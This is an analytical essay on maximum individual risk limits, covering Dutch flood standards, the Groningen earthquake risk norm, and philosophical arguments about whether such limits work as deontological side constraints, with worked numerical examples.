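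The new flood standards took effect on 1 January 2017. The Delta Programme's *What are the consequences of the new policy relating to flood risk* describes the guiding principle as a base level of protection for everyone behind the dikes, with a probability of drowning of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The trade publication Dutch Water Sector reports that the government divided the defences into more than 200 stretches and gave each a standard between 1 in 300 and 1 in 1,000,000 a year. According to a University of Twente master's thesis (Westerhof, 2019), the standards for most stretches rest on the individual limit and a cost-benefit analysis. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection*, a guide from the Dutch expertise network for flood protection (ENW), adds societal risk as a third criterion. The strictest result sets the standard.

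For the individual limit, let m be the share of people who die if they are present during a flood, and e the share who leave in time. The highest permissible flood probability is

P = 1 in 100,000 ÷ (m × (1 − e))

For the cost-benefit test, suppose that making a flood ten times less likely always costs C, that a flood causes damage D, including a value for deaths, and that r is the annual discount rate. Leaving out economic growth and rising water levels, the total cost of dikes and floods is lowest when

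P = r × C ÷ (2.3 × D)

Two hypothetical stretches of dike show how either test can decide the standard. One protects a small, deep polder with 200 residents, and the other protects a city. The discount rate is 5% for both.

| | Polder | City |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those present who die in a flood | 4% | 0.5% |
| Share who leave in time | 25% | 20% |
| Damage from a flood | €200 million | €20 billion |
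| Cost of making a flood ten times less likely | €30 million | €200 million |
| Flood probability allowed by the individual limit | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Flood probability with the lowest total cost | 1 in 300 | 1 in 4,600 |
| Test that sets the standard | Individual limit | Cost-benefit analysis |

If cost-benefit analysis alone set the dike standards, each polder resident would have an annual risk of about 1 in 10,000, more than 100 times the risk to a city resident. The city's residents are safer because a flood there is less deadly and because their neighbours' property helps to justify a better dike. The individual limit reduces the polder residents' risk to a tenth of that level. This costs about €30 million and prevents damage and deaths worth about €12 million, so the net cost is €18 million, or €90,000 per polder resident. The limit has no effect in the city.

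The third test matters where one flood could kill many people. The government also sets higher standards to protect vital infrastructure. The strictest standard, 1 in 1,000,000, applies to a short stretch of dike near the Borssele nuclear power station, because a flood there could do far more damage than an ordinary flood.

Dutch planners present the flood limit's base level as the protection people will have in 2050. Until then, the government has to strengthen the dikes that fall short, but the limit does not forbid anyone to live behind them. This partly reflects a distinction Jongejan draws between industrial and flood hazards. A chemical plant imposes a risk on its neighbours, whereas a dike provides a service that residents could hardly organise individually. The flood limit sets a minimum level for that service.

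### Gas and earthquakes in Groningen

The Groningen gas field, in the north-east of the Netherlands, is one of the largest in the world. NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, began production there in 1963. A parliamentary inquiry calculated in 2023 that the field had earned the Dutch state about €363 billion and the two companies about €65 billion. Extracting the gas compacted the rock beneath the province and caused earthquakes. These are small but shallow, and the brick houses above were not built to withstand them.

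In August 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 struck near the village of Huizinge. The mining regulator advised the government in January 2013 to cut gas production as quickly and as far as was realistic. The minister ordered more research first, and production that year rose to about 54 billion cubic metres, the highest in decades. There was no individual risk limit for earthquakes at the time.

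In 2015 a committee chaired by Henry Meijdam recommended a risk limit for earthquakes caused by gas extraction, and the government adopted it. The annual risk that such an earthquake kills a person in or near a given building should be no more than 1 in 100,000. This limit was ten times as high as the one for chemical plants and the same as the one the government was preparing for floods, even though companies and the state were imposing the earthquake risk for profit. For a transitional period, the government tolerated risks of up to 1 in 10,000 in existing houses while builders strengthened them.

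The government could meet the norm by strengthening houses, extracting less gas, or both. It had begun to cut production before it adopted the norm, and by late 2017 the annual cap was down to 21.6 billion cubic metres. In November 2017 the country's highest administrative court overturned the production decision because the minister had not adequately justified it. Two months later there was another strong earthquake, near Zeerijp. The mining regulator then used the norm to work out a cap and advised the government to reduce production to 12 billion cubic metres a year as soon as possible.

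In March 2018 the government went further and announced that it would end production by 2030. That summer, an official advisory council on mining gave a central estimate of about 1,500 buildings that failed the norm, and said about 5,700 more might fail once it allowed for uncertainty. These numbers were already lower because of the planned cuts.

A cost-benefit analysis that counted only deaths would not have supported the cuts. If each of the 7,200 buildings had 2.5 residents, each facing an annual risk of death of 5 in 100,000, the expected toll would be 0.9 deaths a year. Preventing all of them would be worth €9 million a year, at €10 million per death. Reducing production from 21.6 to 12 billion cubic metres, at a price of 20 cents per cubic metre, would forgo €1.9 billion of gas sales a year, more than 200 times as much. No one has died in a collapsing building in Groningen. A full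 analysis would also include damage to tens of thousands of houses, years of stress for their owners, the cost of strengthening buildings, and the option of selling the gas later, which could narrow the gap considerably.

The norm gave the regulator a number to cite against the gas revenue, but it didn't stop extraction immediately. Production fell below 12 billion cubic metres only in the year that began in October 2019, because the government wanted to be sure that households would still have enough gas. The norm would have allowed some extraction, so it doesn't explain the complete closure. Public anger, court rulings and the loss of trust in the government all contributed. The government kept production to a minimum even when gas prices soared in 2022, stopped it in October 2023 and made the closure permanent by law in 2024. The inquiry concluded that the authorities had structurally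 ignored the interests of Groningen's residents, mostly in the years before residents had a risk limit to appeal to.

The early response to Huizinge is a counterexample to the common complaint that serious accidents lead to strict and very costly safety measures. In 2011 the Dutch interior minister, who suspected that the public and politicians demanded such measures after every serious accident, asked the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent advisory body, about this "risk-regulation reflex". In *Physical Safety*, their 2012 report for the council, van Asselt, de Goede and colleagues found a lack of evidence for such a reflex and argued that the debate should start from good governance, not from the idea that government was failing.

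They also distinguish risk, where experts know the probabilities and effects well enough to calculate them, from uncertainty, where knowledge is incomplete or people disagree about values. A numerical limit is easiest to apply to risks in this sense, such as those of an LPG station, because similar stations have a long record. In Groningen, engineers had to predict how earthquakes stronger than any yet recorded there would affect thousands of different houses. Either 1,500 or 7,200 buildings failed the norm, depending on how much the government allowed for that uncertainty.

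## Whether the limits work as deontological constraints

HSE writes that some risks are "not tolerable whatever the benefits", and a Dutch municipality must refuse new homes inside the one-in-a-million contour however short of housing it is. Rules like these look like side constraints, though a government might also adopt them because it wants everyone to have a basic level of safety, or because it expects a simple ceiling to work better than judging each case separately. The reason seldom affects the decision, but it can when a regulator has to trade one person's risk against other people's.

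### Constraints and goals

The philosopher Robert Nozick set out the distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A government that cares about rights could aim to minimize violations, giving serious ones more weight. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". It would let officials punish a man they knew to be innocent if that stopped a mob from killing people and burning buildings in part of a town. Alternatively, the government could treat rights as side constraints and pursue its goals only through actions that violate nobody's rights. The rule for applying a risk limit L has the structure of a side constraint.

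### Nozick's difficulty with risk

Killing someone violates his rights, but it is less clear whether exposing him to a one-in-a-million risk of death does. If every such risk is a violation, nobody may drive a car, but if only large risks are, a deontological theory has to specify how large a risk must be to count.

Nozick considered multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and calling the action a violation if the product reached some fixed amount. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so the fixed amount can't be more than a penny. The US Department of Transportation values an expected death at $14.2 million, so a penny corresponds to a 0.7 in a billion risk of death. A limit that low, about 1,400 times smaller than one in a million, would rule out most industry and traffic. Nozick could not see a principled way for the tradition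 to draw the line anywhere else.

Nozick is best known for side constraints, but he proposed to handle pollution with a cost-benefit test and compensation. He thought society should presumably permit pollution when its benefits exceed its costs, including the harm from the pollution, and that the people who benefit should compensate those who suffer. He was discussing damage to property, but he counted people's lungs as property. His proposal set no ceiling on anyone's risk.

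The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that this part of the book weakens rights by allowing others to cross a person's boundaries without her consent if they compensate her fully. They still need her consent where full compensation is impossible, as it is for death. In the waste example, the operator of option X could pay each neighbour $14,200 a year for bearing a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, but it could not compensate a neighbour who dies.

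McKerlie (1986, online 2020), in *Rights and Risk*, thinks he can answer Nozick's argument, but that a moral view based on rights still can't deal with risk. A regulator is in an easier position than a theorist, because it can choose a number without deriving it from anyone's rights. Whether the resulting limit works as a side constraint then depends on how it operates. Nozick's account suggests four tests:

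1. Does the limit exclude benefits from the decision, or only give risk a heavy weight?
2. Does it forbid putting one person above the limit even to keep five others below it?
3. Does it restrain those who impose risks, or guarantee protection from any source?
4. Can the person it protects waive it?

A constraint of Nozick's kind would exclude benefits, forbid the trade, restrain only those who impose risks, and allow a waiver. None of the main American, British and Dutch limits does all of this:

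| Limit | Excludes benefits? | Forbids one above to keep five below? | Restrains or guarantees? | Waivable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American benchmark for air pollution | Yes, in the first step | Not always | Restrains | No |
| HSE's tolerability limits | Except for exceptional reasons | Unclear | Restrains | No |
| British radiation dose limits | Yes | Yes, outside emergencies | Restrains | No |
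| Dutch limit for homes near plants | Yes | Yes | Mostly restrains | No |
| Dutch flood limit | Yes | Not in the short term | Guarantees | No |

### Whether benefits count

One way to apply the first test is to imagine an activity's benefits growing while its risk stays the same. If the regulator would eventually approve the activity, the limit only gives the risk a heavy weight.

Under the *Vinyl Chloride* ruling, EPA can't accept a risk because of the activity's benefits, since the first step of its test considers only health. EPA has accepted risks above 1 in 10,000, but its reasons were that the estimates were probably too high and that few people were exposed, not that the activity was beneficial. The American benchmark therefore excludes benefits but isn't a firm ceiling. An override for the sake of benefits has to come from outside EPA's test, as the presidential exemptions for ethylene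 oxide plants did.

Keating (2018) argues in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* that American law contains many standards of this sort and that they express deontological commitments. He defends both safety and feasibility standards. EPA's first step resembles a safety standard, and OSHA's duty to reduce significant risks as far as feasible is a feasibility standard. Both kinds of standard bar comparing costs with benefits, but only a safety standard can set a maximum risk. The feasibility standard for benzene left workers with a risk of about 10 in 1,000 over a working life.

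HSE allows an activity above its tolerability limits for "exceptional reasons", and a large enough benefit might be one. The legal dose limits have no such exception for planned work. The Dutch limit for homes doesn't depend on how useful a particular plant or housing estate is, but officials originally chose it by comparing costs and benefits for the whole country.

That history shows why the first test isn't enough by itself. Some consequentialists judge rules by their results and individual acts by the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on deontology explains that they hope to avoid approving acts that most people find plainly wrong, such as killing an innocent person for a better outcome. A government that reasoned this way could forbid municipalities to weigh benefits because it expected them to do it badly. Its limit would exclude benefits as strictly as a deontologist's,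 but the government would drop it if the results were poor.

### One person above the limit, five below

Suppose five firms in a city each run an old waste burner, and each burner gives one neighbour an annual risk of death of 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. The city cannot close the burners, but all five would shut if it built an incinerator, which would expose one other person to the same risk. Someone who wants as few people as possible above the limit would build the incinerator, but someone who sees the limit as a constraint on the city's own actions would not.

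EPA uses both a goal and a ceiling. The goal, in the second step of its 1989 rule, is "protecting the greatest number of persons possible" to a lifetime risk of one in a million. This favours the incinerator, which reduces the number of people at high risk from five to one. The MIR is the same whether one person or five face the highest risk, so the city would get no credit for this reduction under a rigid ceiling on the MIR. But EPA's ceiling isn't rigid, so the agency could accept the incinerator, much as it accepted the coke plants partly because few people near them had a high risk.

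The British dose limits are closer to a constraint. If five workers were each going to receive 30 mSv during planned maintenance, the employer could not spare them by giving a sixth worker 60 mSv. It would have to find a method that kept all six under 20 mSv, or not do the work. There may be no such method in an emergency, for which the ICRP recommends reference levels instead of limits. So the dose limit applies when the employer has time to plan, but not in the situations most likely to force a choice between one person and five.

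A Dutch municipality that wanted to move five families away from a dangerous plant could not put even one permanent replacement home inside another plant's risk contour. Flood protection is different because the government can't strengthen every dike at once. It may leave one polder above the limit for years while it brings five others below it, but it must bring the sixth below the limit by 2050.

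A regulator that treats a limit as a constraint can still have goals in enforcing it. HSE's principles of good regulation include concentrating inspectors' work on the most serious or worst-controlled risks. An inspector with time for one visit may go to the site with five people above the limit rather than the site with one. She has violated no constraint because she hasn't put the remaining person at risk, whereas the city that built the incinerator would have violated one.

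### Imposed risks and natural ones

For Nozick, basic rights are claims that other people not do certain things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a right to be protected arises only through special dealings, such as a contract. A side constraint on risk would therefore restrict what factories and governments may do, but it would not give anyone a right to protection from the sea.

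The American and British limits fit this description. When EPA judges whether a risk is acceptable, it can consider other plants nearby and other pollutants that a plant releases, but it doesn't count natural hazards towards the benchmark. The British dose limit for the public also leaves out natural radiation. If it were a guarantee against radiation from every source, it would be breached almost everywhere.

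The Dutch limit for homes also restrains people who put others at risk, including not only a plant's owner but also the municipality that plans houses beside the plant. The authorities can comply by moving the houses or by making the plant safer.

The flood limit can't be a constraint of Nozick's kind, because a government that built no dikes would not have imposed the risk of drowning on anyone. The Dutch government took on a duty to protect people from something it did not cause when it promised every resident behind the dikes an annual risk of no more than 1 in 100,000. It then chose the same figure for the Groningen earthquakes, which the gas companies and the state did cause. That choice makes sense if the limit is a basic level of safety that people should have whatever threatens them. It is harder to explain if the limit is meant to stop people from endangering others, since the Dutch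 limit for homes near chemical plants is ten times as strict.

### Whether people can waive the limit

People can usually waive their own rights. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a boxer agrees to be hit, so his opponent does not wrong him by hitting him. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, likewise holds that others may impose some risks on a person only with her consent, and other risks without it.

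Regulators seem to give consent some weight, because they let workers bear more risk than neighbours. HSE's limit is ten times as high for workers as for the public, and the British dose limit is 20 times as high. Adler notes that OSHA is also more permissive than EPA or FDA. A worker has usually chosen the job and is paid for it. But consent isn't the only possible explanation, since HSE says it derived its limits for the activities that are hardest to control.

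Workers also cannot waive the limit. A welder may not do a planned repair at 60 mSv, even if he volunteers in return for double pay. The same applies to someone who wants a cheap house inside a Dutch risk contour, where her risk of death would be 2 in a million a year. If she valued her safety at the American rate of $14.2 million per expected death, a discount of about $28 a year would compensate her for the risk. The municipality must still refuse permission for the house, even though the limit exists to protect people like her.

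There are practical reasons for refusing waivers. Workers who need the money might agree to almost any risk, and a child in the cheap house has not agreed to live there. A factory's neighbours all breathe the same air, so one of them can't accept a higher concentration without imposing it on the rest. These reasons support a public rule that binds everybody, but they don't make the limit a right that each person controls.

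### Four readings of a limit

There are at least four ways to understand a maximum individual risk:

- **An absolute right.** Nobody may put a person above the limit without her consent, whatever the benefits. The British dose limits come closest to this in planned work, though without the possibility of consent.
- **A right that gives way.** This is the moderate deontologists' view, also known as threshold deontology. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls such rules threshold constraints. Even Nozick left open whether rights hold when respecting them would lead to a moral catastrophe. HSE's exceptional reasons fit this reading, with a lower threshold than catastrophe.
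- **A guaranteed minimum of safety.** The state owes everyone protection down to the limit, whoever or whatever causes the risk. The Dutch flood limit is the clearest example.
- **A welfare function.** There is no right or guarantee, but high individual risks count for much more than their share of the expected deaths.

The last reading belongs to the same family as Adler's position in his 2025 book, which evaluates policies by adding up everyone's lifetime well-being. In the prioritarian version, gains to people who are badly off count for more. Adler weights well-being and not risk itself, but a regulator could apply the same idea to risk. Suppose that the cost of putting one person at an annual risk r is

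v × r × (1 + (r/L)<sup>6</sup>)

where v is $14.2 million and L is 1 in 10,000. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis the cost would be just v × r. The extra term makes each expected death count as follows:

| Each person's annual risk | Value of one expected death |
|---|---|
| A tenth of L | $14.2 million |
| Half of L | $14.4 million |
| L | $28.4 million |
| Twice L | $923 million |
| Ten times L | $14.2 trillion |

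Option X in the waste example exposes 100 neighbours to a risk of ten times L and causes 0.1 expected deaths a year, which this function values at $1.42 trillion. No waste disposal is worth that much, so the regulator would reject X just as if there were a limit. Below half of L, the function is almost the same as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A much gentler version, with an exponent of 1 instead of 6, would also favour Y, which would cost $14.2 million a year compared with $15.6 million for X. British practice below the limit already works somewhat like this, since the disproportion factor rises with the risk.

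The four readings come apart in less ordinary cases. With an exponent of 6, putting one person at twice the limit costs $184,600 a year, which leads to these verdicts:

| | Build the incinerator that closes five burners? | Permit a factory worth $10 million a year that puts one person at twice the limit? | Spend $1 million a year to protect one person whom a river puts at twice the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
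| Absolute right | No | No | Not required |
| Right that gives way | Probably not | Only if $10 million passes the threshold | Not required |
| Guaranteed minimum | Yes, if the city can't protect all six | No | Required |
| Welfare function | Yes | Yes | Not worth it |

A regulator could make the function stricter. With an exponent of 20, putting one person at twice the limit would cost about $3 billion a year, and the regulator would reject the factory and build the flood defence, as a guaranteed minimum would require. But the regulator would still approve the incinerator, because with any exponent the function assigns a higher cost to five people at twice the limit than to one, regardless of who put them there.

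Adler notes in *Why De Minimis?* that a side constraint forbids each agent to do something himself, even to prevent others from doing the same. The city and the five firms would therefore need different rankings of the same outcomes. A single welfare function can't provide them, even though it can be as strict as any limit.

### Adler's argument against deontological thresholds

Adler argues that a deontologist can't justify the limits regulators use, even though regulators rarely face choices as clear-cut as the incinerator example. He considers the idea that one person wrongs another only if the risk he imposes on her exceeds some low threshold, and examines what this would mean for a constraint on causing death and a constraint on imposing risk.

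Adler begins with a man who plays Russian roulette with a woman, for thrills, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. The bomb explodes and kills her. If the threshold is 1 in a million, the man has not wronged her, which few deontologists would accept. They could drop the threshold for deliberate risks and keep it for by-products of useful activities such as driving, but Adler replies that the benefits of the activity would then justify the risk, rather than its small size. He imagines a chemical that is harmless except to people with a very rare mutation, who die early. One form of the chemical also greatly improves these people's health while they are alive, and the other does them no good. Under a threshold, a polluter who releases either form has done nothing wrong, but Adler thinks deontologists should condemn him if he releases the form with no benefit.

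Another defence is that people compensate each other by sharing risks. The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that everyone would agree to let others impose normal risks of death in return for the freedom to do the same. Nozick pointed out that children killed by such risks never get that freedom. Adler objects that people are compensated by the benefits of a practice, not by the danger to everyone else. A person with more than the normal risk from driving might still gain if driving were very useful to everybody, while a person with only the normal risk would lose if it were nearly useless.

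For a constraint on imposing risk, Adler draws on McCarthy, who holds that any risk of death infringes the constraint, however small, but that large enough benefits can justify it. Adler turns this into a rule that the benefits must be at least m times the value of the expected deaths, where m is well above 1. He applies it to a factory that saves money by using a dirtier process, and values each death at $6 million. The last row of the table assumes that m is 10:

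| | Original process | Risks a hundred times lower | Risks and savings both a hundred times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest individual risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value of those deaths | $60 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Savings a year | $70 million | $70 million | $0.7 million |
| Savings divided by value of deaths | 1.17 | 117 | 1.17 |
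| Permitted? | No | Yes | No |

The last two processes impose the same individual risk, but only one of them is permissible. Permissibility depends on the ratio of benefits to expected deaths, so a cut-off at one in a million would give the wrong answer for one of them.

Adler was writing mainly about low thresholds, but his rule is also incompatible with a high ceiling. If the original process saved $6 billion a year, the ratio would be 100 and the rule would permit the process, even if the ten expected deaths were all among a thousand people who each had a 1 in 100 chance of dying that year.

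### A reply to Adler

The bomb and the useless chemical show that imposing a small risk can be wrong, but they don't count against capping large risks, because a cap doesn't imply that every risk below it is acceptable. A regulator can require a justification for every risk and also refuse to accept any justification above a certain level. HSE does roughly this, since it enforces a duty to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, which continues below the limit. A polluter who released a useless poison would violate that duty however low the probability of harm.

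Adler's ratio is a more serious problem for a ceiling, but it depends on steps that a deontologist can reject. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum argues that deontologists should not handle risk by multiplying probabilities by values. He says that when someone can't know that an act is in her power, she has different actions to choose from, not just a risk-weighted version of the choice she would face under certainty. Adler's rule needs that multiplication to turn many small risks into a number of expected deaths.

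The rule also adds up the risks to different people, and Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, give a reason not to. They respond to a puzzle about moral certainty in which officials may detain a person only if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. X and Y each have an independent 4% chance of being innocent, so the officials may detain either. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8%, which suggests that the officials may not detain both. Aboodi and colleagues answer that rights belong to individuals and that X and Y have no further right as a pair, so whether the officials may detain each man depends only on the chance that he himself is innocent.

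If the same is true of pollution, a neighbour's claim depends on her own risk, not on the expected deaths in the whole population. Ten deaths among ten million people then differ morally from ten deaths among a thousand, and a limit on individual risk is a natural way to treat them differently. I think this is the best reply to Adler because it explains why a deontologist would look at individual risk.

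The deontological argument does not supply a number or explain why benefits to others should stop counting at exactly 1 in 10,000. A deontologist could say that the boundary is vague and that the law has to fix a figure within it, as it does for speed limits. But the range is wide. Justice Stevens's examples of a clearly insignificant risk and a plausibly significant one differed by a factor of a million.

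Probability may be the wrong measure. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, tries to solve puzzles about a right against risk by distinguishing how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If the right concerns abnormality, two hazards with the same one-in-a-million probability could differ morally, and no numerical limit would reflect the difference.

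McCarthy's distinction between risks that need consent and risks that don't suggests a more definite role for a ceiling. A factory could impose a risk below the ceiling on its neighbours if the benefits were large enough, but it would need the agreement of each person at risk to go above it. This would help explain why workers have looser limits, but it would also require changes to existing rules. EPA could no longer accept a higher risk on the grounds that few people faced it, and a Dutch municipality would have to let an informed adult move into a cheap house beside a chemical plant.

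## Arguments for setting a maximum at all

There can be good reasons for a limit even if it fails the four tests of a constraint. Most defenders of a limit start from an objection that the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* raises to maximising expected benefits, which is that a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another. This objection doesn't by itself require a maximum, because a regulator could also respond by giving extra weight to people at high risk or by making sure that everyone shares in the gains.

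### A right against risk

In *The Realm of Rights*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) imagines a landowner who clears his land by throwing logs into the road. A man who walks to work that way sees a log in time and doesn't trip. The landowner acted wrongly, although he harmed nobody. One explanation, which Thomson calls the Risk Thesis, is that everybody has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. But if this thesis is true, the landowner also wronged a man who was in Hong Kong that day, because that man might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log. Thomson would prefer a theory of rights that doesn't imply this.

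The High-Risk Thesis, the view that people have a right against high risks only, would leave out the man in Hong Kong. Thomson asks how high a risk has to be to count, and finds no answer. She also points out that the walker might have bruised himself, broken an arm or broken his neck, so there is no single harm whose probability anyone could compare with a threshold. Regulators avoid this second problem by choosing one harm, such as death or cancer, and ignoring the rest.

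Thomson relies on neither thesis in the end. She thinks the landowner acted wrongly mainly because throwing logs into the road is illegal, and that lawmakers presumably banned it because the danger would grow greatly if everyone could do it. If the town had set aside a stretch of road for dumping, he would have done nothing wrong. On this view, exceeding a legal limit can be wrong even if the figure had no moral significance before the law adopted it, so lawmakers still need some other reason for choosing that figure.

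McCarthy accepts the Risk Thesis. The usual objection is that it would forbid almost everything people do, which Holm calls the "Paralysis Problem" in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. McCarthy replies that rights aren't absolute. A man who suddenly needs a drug to survive may take a little from a neighbour who is away on holiday, though he then owes her compensation. Similarly, a small benefit is enough to justify a small risk, but larger risks need larger benefits. A drive in the country justifies a one-in-a-million risk to someone who lives by the road. Speeding usually needs a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital.

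McCarthy thinks that some risks at the top of this scale, such as exposing someone to high levels of radiation, are so great that no amount of good would normally justify them. His theory therefore has a maximum, but he doesn't say where it lies. Adler's version of the theory, which requires benefits to exceed expected deaths by a fixed ratio, leaves out this maximum.

McCarthy opposes limiting the right to high risks. He describes a man who could dump a noxious chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, or in a river, giving a million people a one-in-a-million risk. If only the first risk is high enough to infringe a right, the man has a reason to choose the river, where the expected number of deaths is 100,000 times as large. McCarthy suggests that the rights of the million people add up to a stronger objection, though he admits that philosophers understand little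 about how rights add up. Aboodi and colleagues' view that rights belong only to individuals would rule out adding them up.

Smith raises a different objection. A man who makes toast imposes a tiny risk of a fatal fire on his neighbour, perhaps one in billions. If this infringes her right, then wanting toast is enough to outweigh a right, which Smith finds jarring. A threshold would avoid this, but, as with Adler's bomb, it would also permit Russian roulette at low enough odds. McCarthy could condemn the roulette because the player intends to impose the risk. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays because somebody offers him a slice of toast if he does. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but his reason for playing is hardly better than fun.

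The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that people have a right against risk because a risk can diminish their autonomy even if no harm follows. According to a review in Jotwell, he measures risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would have gathered before acting. This standard helps to settle whose estimate of the probability counts, but not how high the probability may be. Under it, a factory owner who fails to investigate is still responsible for risks that a reasonable investigation would have revealed, but not for those that nobody could have discovered.

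Sven Ove Hansson includes an exception in the right itself. He holds that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but most of them are better off in a society with cars. The exception makes it much harder to justify a large risk to one person. At $14.2 million per expected death, someone with an annual risk of one in a million needs only $14.20 a year in benefits to offset the risk, while each neighbour of option X in the waste example needs $14,200. But if the neighbours did receive that much from a fair system, Hansson's condition would permit the risk.

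A supporter of cost-benefit analysis could claim to meet the condition without any limit. In *Risk, Death, and Time*, Adler discusses Judge Williams's argument that almost everyone gains from a system that balances costs against benefits, if the gains are judged before anyone knows who will die. Adler rejects this way of judging gains. He imagines a man, Eric, who steps onto a bridge that looks sound but is about to collapse. Eric's decision is sensible, but it makes him worse off, and a bystander who knew about the bridge and cared about Eric would stop him. Similarly, a person who dies young because of a policy hasn't benefited from it, even if she would have voted for it. If "advantage" means expected advantage, Adler's objection also counts against Hansson's system, even with a limit, because some people die from risks below any limit above zero.

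### The person with the strongest complaint

Contractualism is the view that morality consists of principles that people could justify to one another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object to a principle only on behalf of individuals, so small complaints from many people don't add up to a large one. In one of Scanlon's examples, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician at a television station, and is giving him painful shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him, because no single viewer's loss comes close to his.

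Comparing individual people's complaints seems to favour the person with the highest risk, but only if a complaint about a possible death becomes weaker as the death becomes less likely. If it doesn't, a one-in-a-million risk of death to ten million people will probably kill about ten of them, each with a complaint as strong as anyone could have, and the size of each person's risk hardly matters. Scanlon took roughly this view in 1998, but later accepted that complaints should be discounted by probability.

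Even with discounting, the test doesn't produce a fixed maximum, because it always compares one person's complaint with another's. Consider a plant that uses ethylene oxide and could reduce its nearest neighbour's risk only by shutting down:

| If the plant closes | Strongest complaint against closing it | Highest annual risk the neighbour would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Spices become dearer | One buyer loses 10 cents a year | About 7 in a billion |
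| A medical device becomes unavailable | One patient's risk of dying this year rises by 1 in 50 | About 1 in 50 |

The first row converts 10 cents into a risk at $14.2 million per expected death. The neighbour's maximum is nearly three million times as high in the second row, although her exposure is the same. Under the *Vinyl Chloride* ruling, by contrast, EPA would have to ignore both the spices and the device when deciding whether her risk was acceptable.

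A contractualist could reply that Scanlon's test applies to general principles, so people might reasonably insist on a principle with a fixed limit to help them plan their lives and avoid depending on an official's judgement. This is a plausible defence of having a limit, but it relies on practical facts about officials and planning, and those facts would also have to determine how high the limit should be.

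Comparing complaints more clearly supports giving priority to people at high risk. Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* describes two men, Ahmed with a 50% chance of surviving the year and Bogart with a 67% chance, who are alike in every other relevant way. A doctor can raise either man's chance by ten percentage points. The expected number of deaths is the same whichever man she helps, but Stefánsson thinks she should help Ahmed, because Bogart is already more likely to survive and so has a weaker claim.

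With an added assumption about how to combine small benefits, Stefánsson extends this to a trapped miner who will certainly die without a rescue and has a 98% chance of survival with one. Spending the same money on safety would raise the survival chances of 100 other miners from 98% to 98.98% each. Both options prevent 0.98 expected deaths, and Stefánsson would rescue the trapped miner.

His principle applies at every level of risk. It favours helping someone with a risk of 2 in a million over someone with a risk of 1 in a million, just as it favours Ahmed over Bogart, so it doesn't treat 1 in 10,000 differently from any other level. The basic principle also doesn't settle what the doctor should do if she could help Bogart more than Ahmed, which is the kind of choice where keeping to a limit means giving up a larger benefit.

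### Sharing risk fairly

A limit also makes risks more equal by bringing down the highest ones. In *Equity and Public Risk*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1980) showed that a preference for equal risks can conflict with a preference for avoiding catastrophes. The conflict is easiest to see with two people. The table adapts figures from Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. The expected number of deaths is 0.75 in every row:

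| | Each person's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal risks, independent | 50% and 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Equal risks, independent | 37.5% each | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| Equal risks, never die together | 37.5% each | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Equal risks, always die together | 37.5% each | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

Making independent risks equal raises the chance that both people die from 12.5% to 14.1%, and also raises the chance that nobody dies. A planner who cares most about avoiding a double death should therefore keep the risks unequal. Keeney concluded that a planner who prefers equal risks, and who judges results only by the number of deaths, must prefer equal chances of no deaths and two deaths to the certainty of one.

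The last two rows show why this conflict isn't inevitable. Bernard and colleagues point out that Keeney assumed the risks were independent, but many disasters threaten several people at once. If equalising the risks also makes the two people less likely to die together, it can reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

At the levels where regulators set limits, the chance of people dying together depends far more on whether their risks are linked than on Keeney's effect. If one neighbour has a risk of 2 in 10,000 and the other has none, the hazard can't kill both. If each has an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance that both die is only 1 in 100 million. But if the risk comes from an explosion that would kill both, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

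Planners may not know how individual risks are linked. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an earthquake that threatens three buildings. If a planner fully protects two and leaves the third unprotected, exactly one will collapse. If she spreads the protection evenly, each has a 1 in 3 chance of collapse. The expected number of collapses is still one, but depending on how the risks are linked, exactly one building might always fall, or there might be a 1 in 3 chance of losing all three. The paper proves that, in Keeney's model, making the risks more equal always makes the distribution of total losses more uncertain. A regulator who lowers the highest risks by spreading them around may therefore know less about how bad the worst disaster could be.

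It isn't clear which of the two aims the public prefers. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked people to compare the certain loss of one unidentified life in a group with an independent risk of 1/N to each of its N members. Most preferred the certain loss, which avoids any chance of many deaths. But Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies from several fields and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

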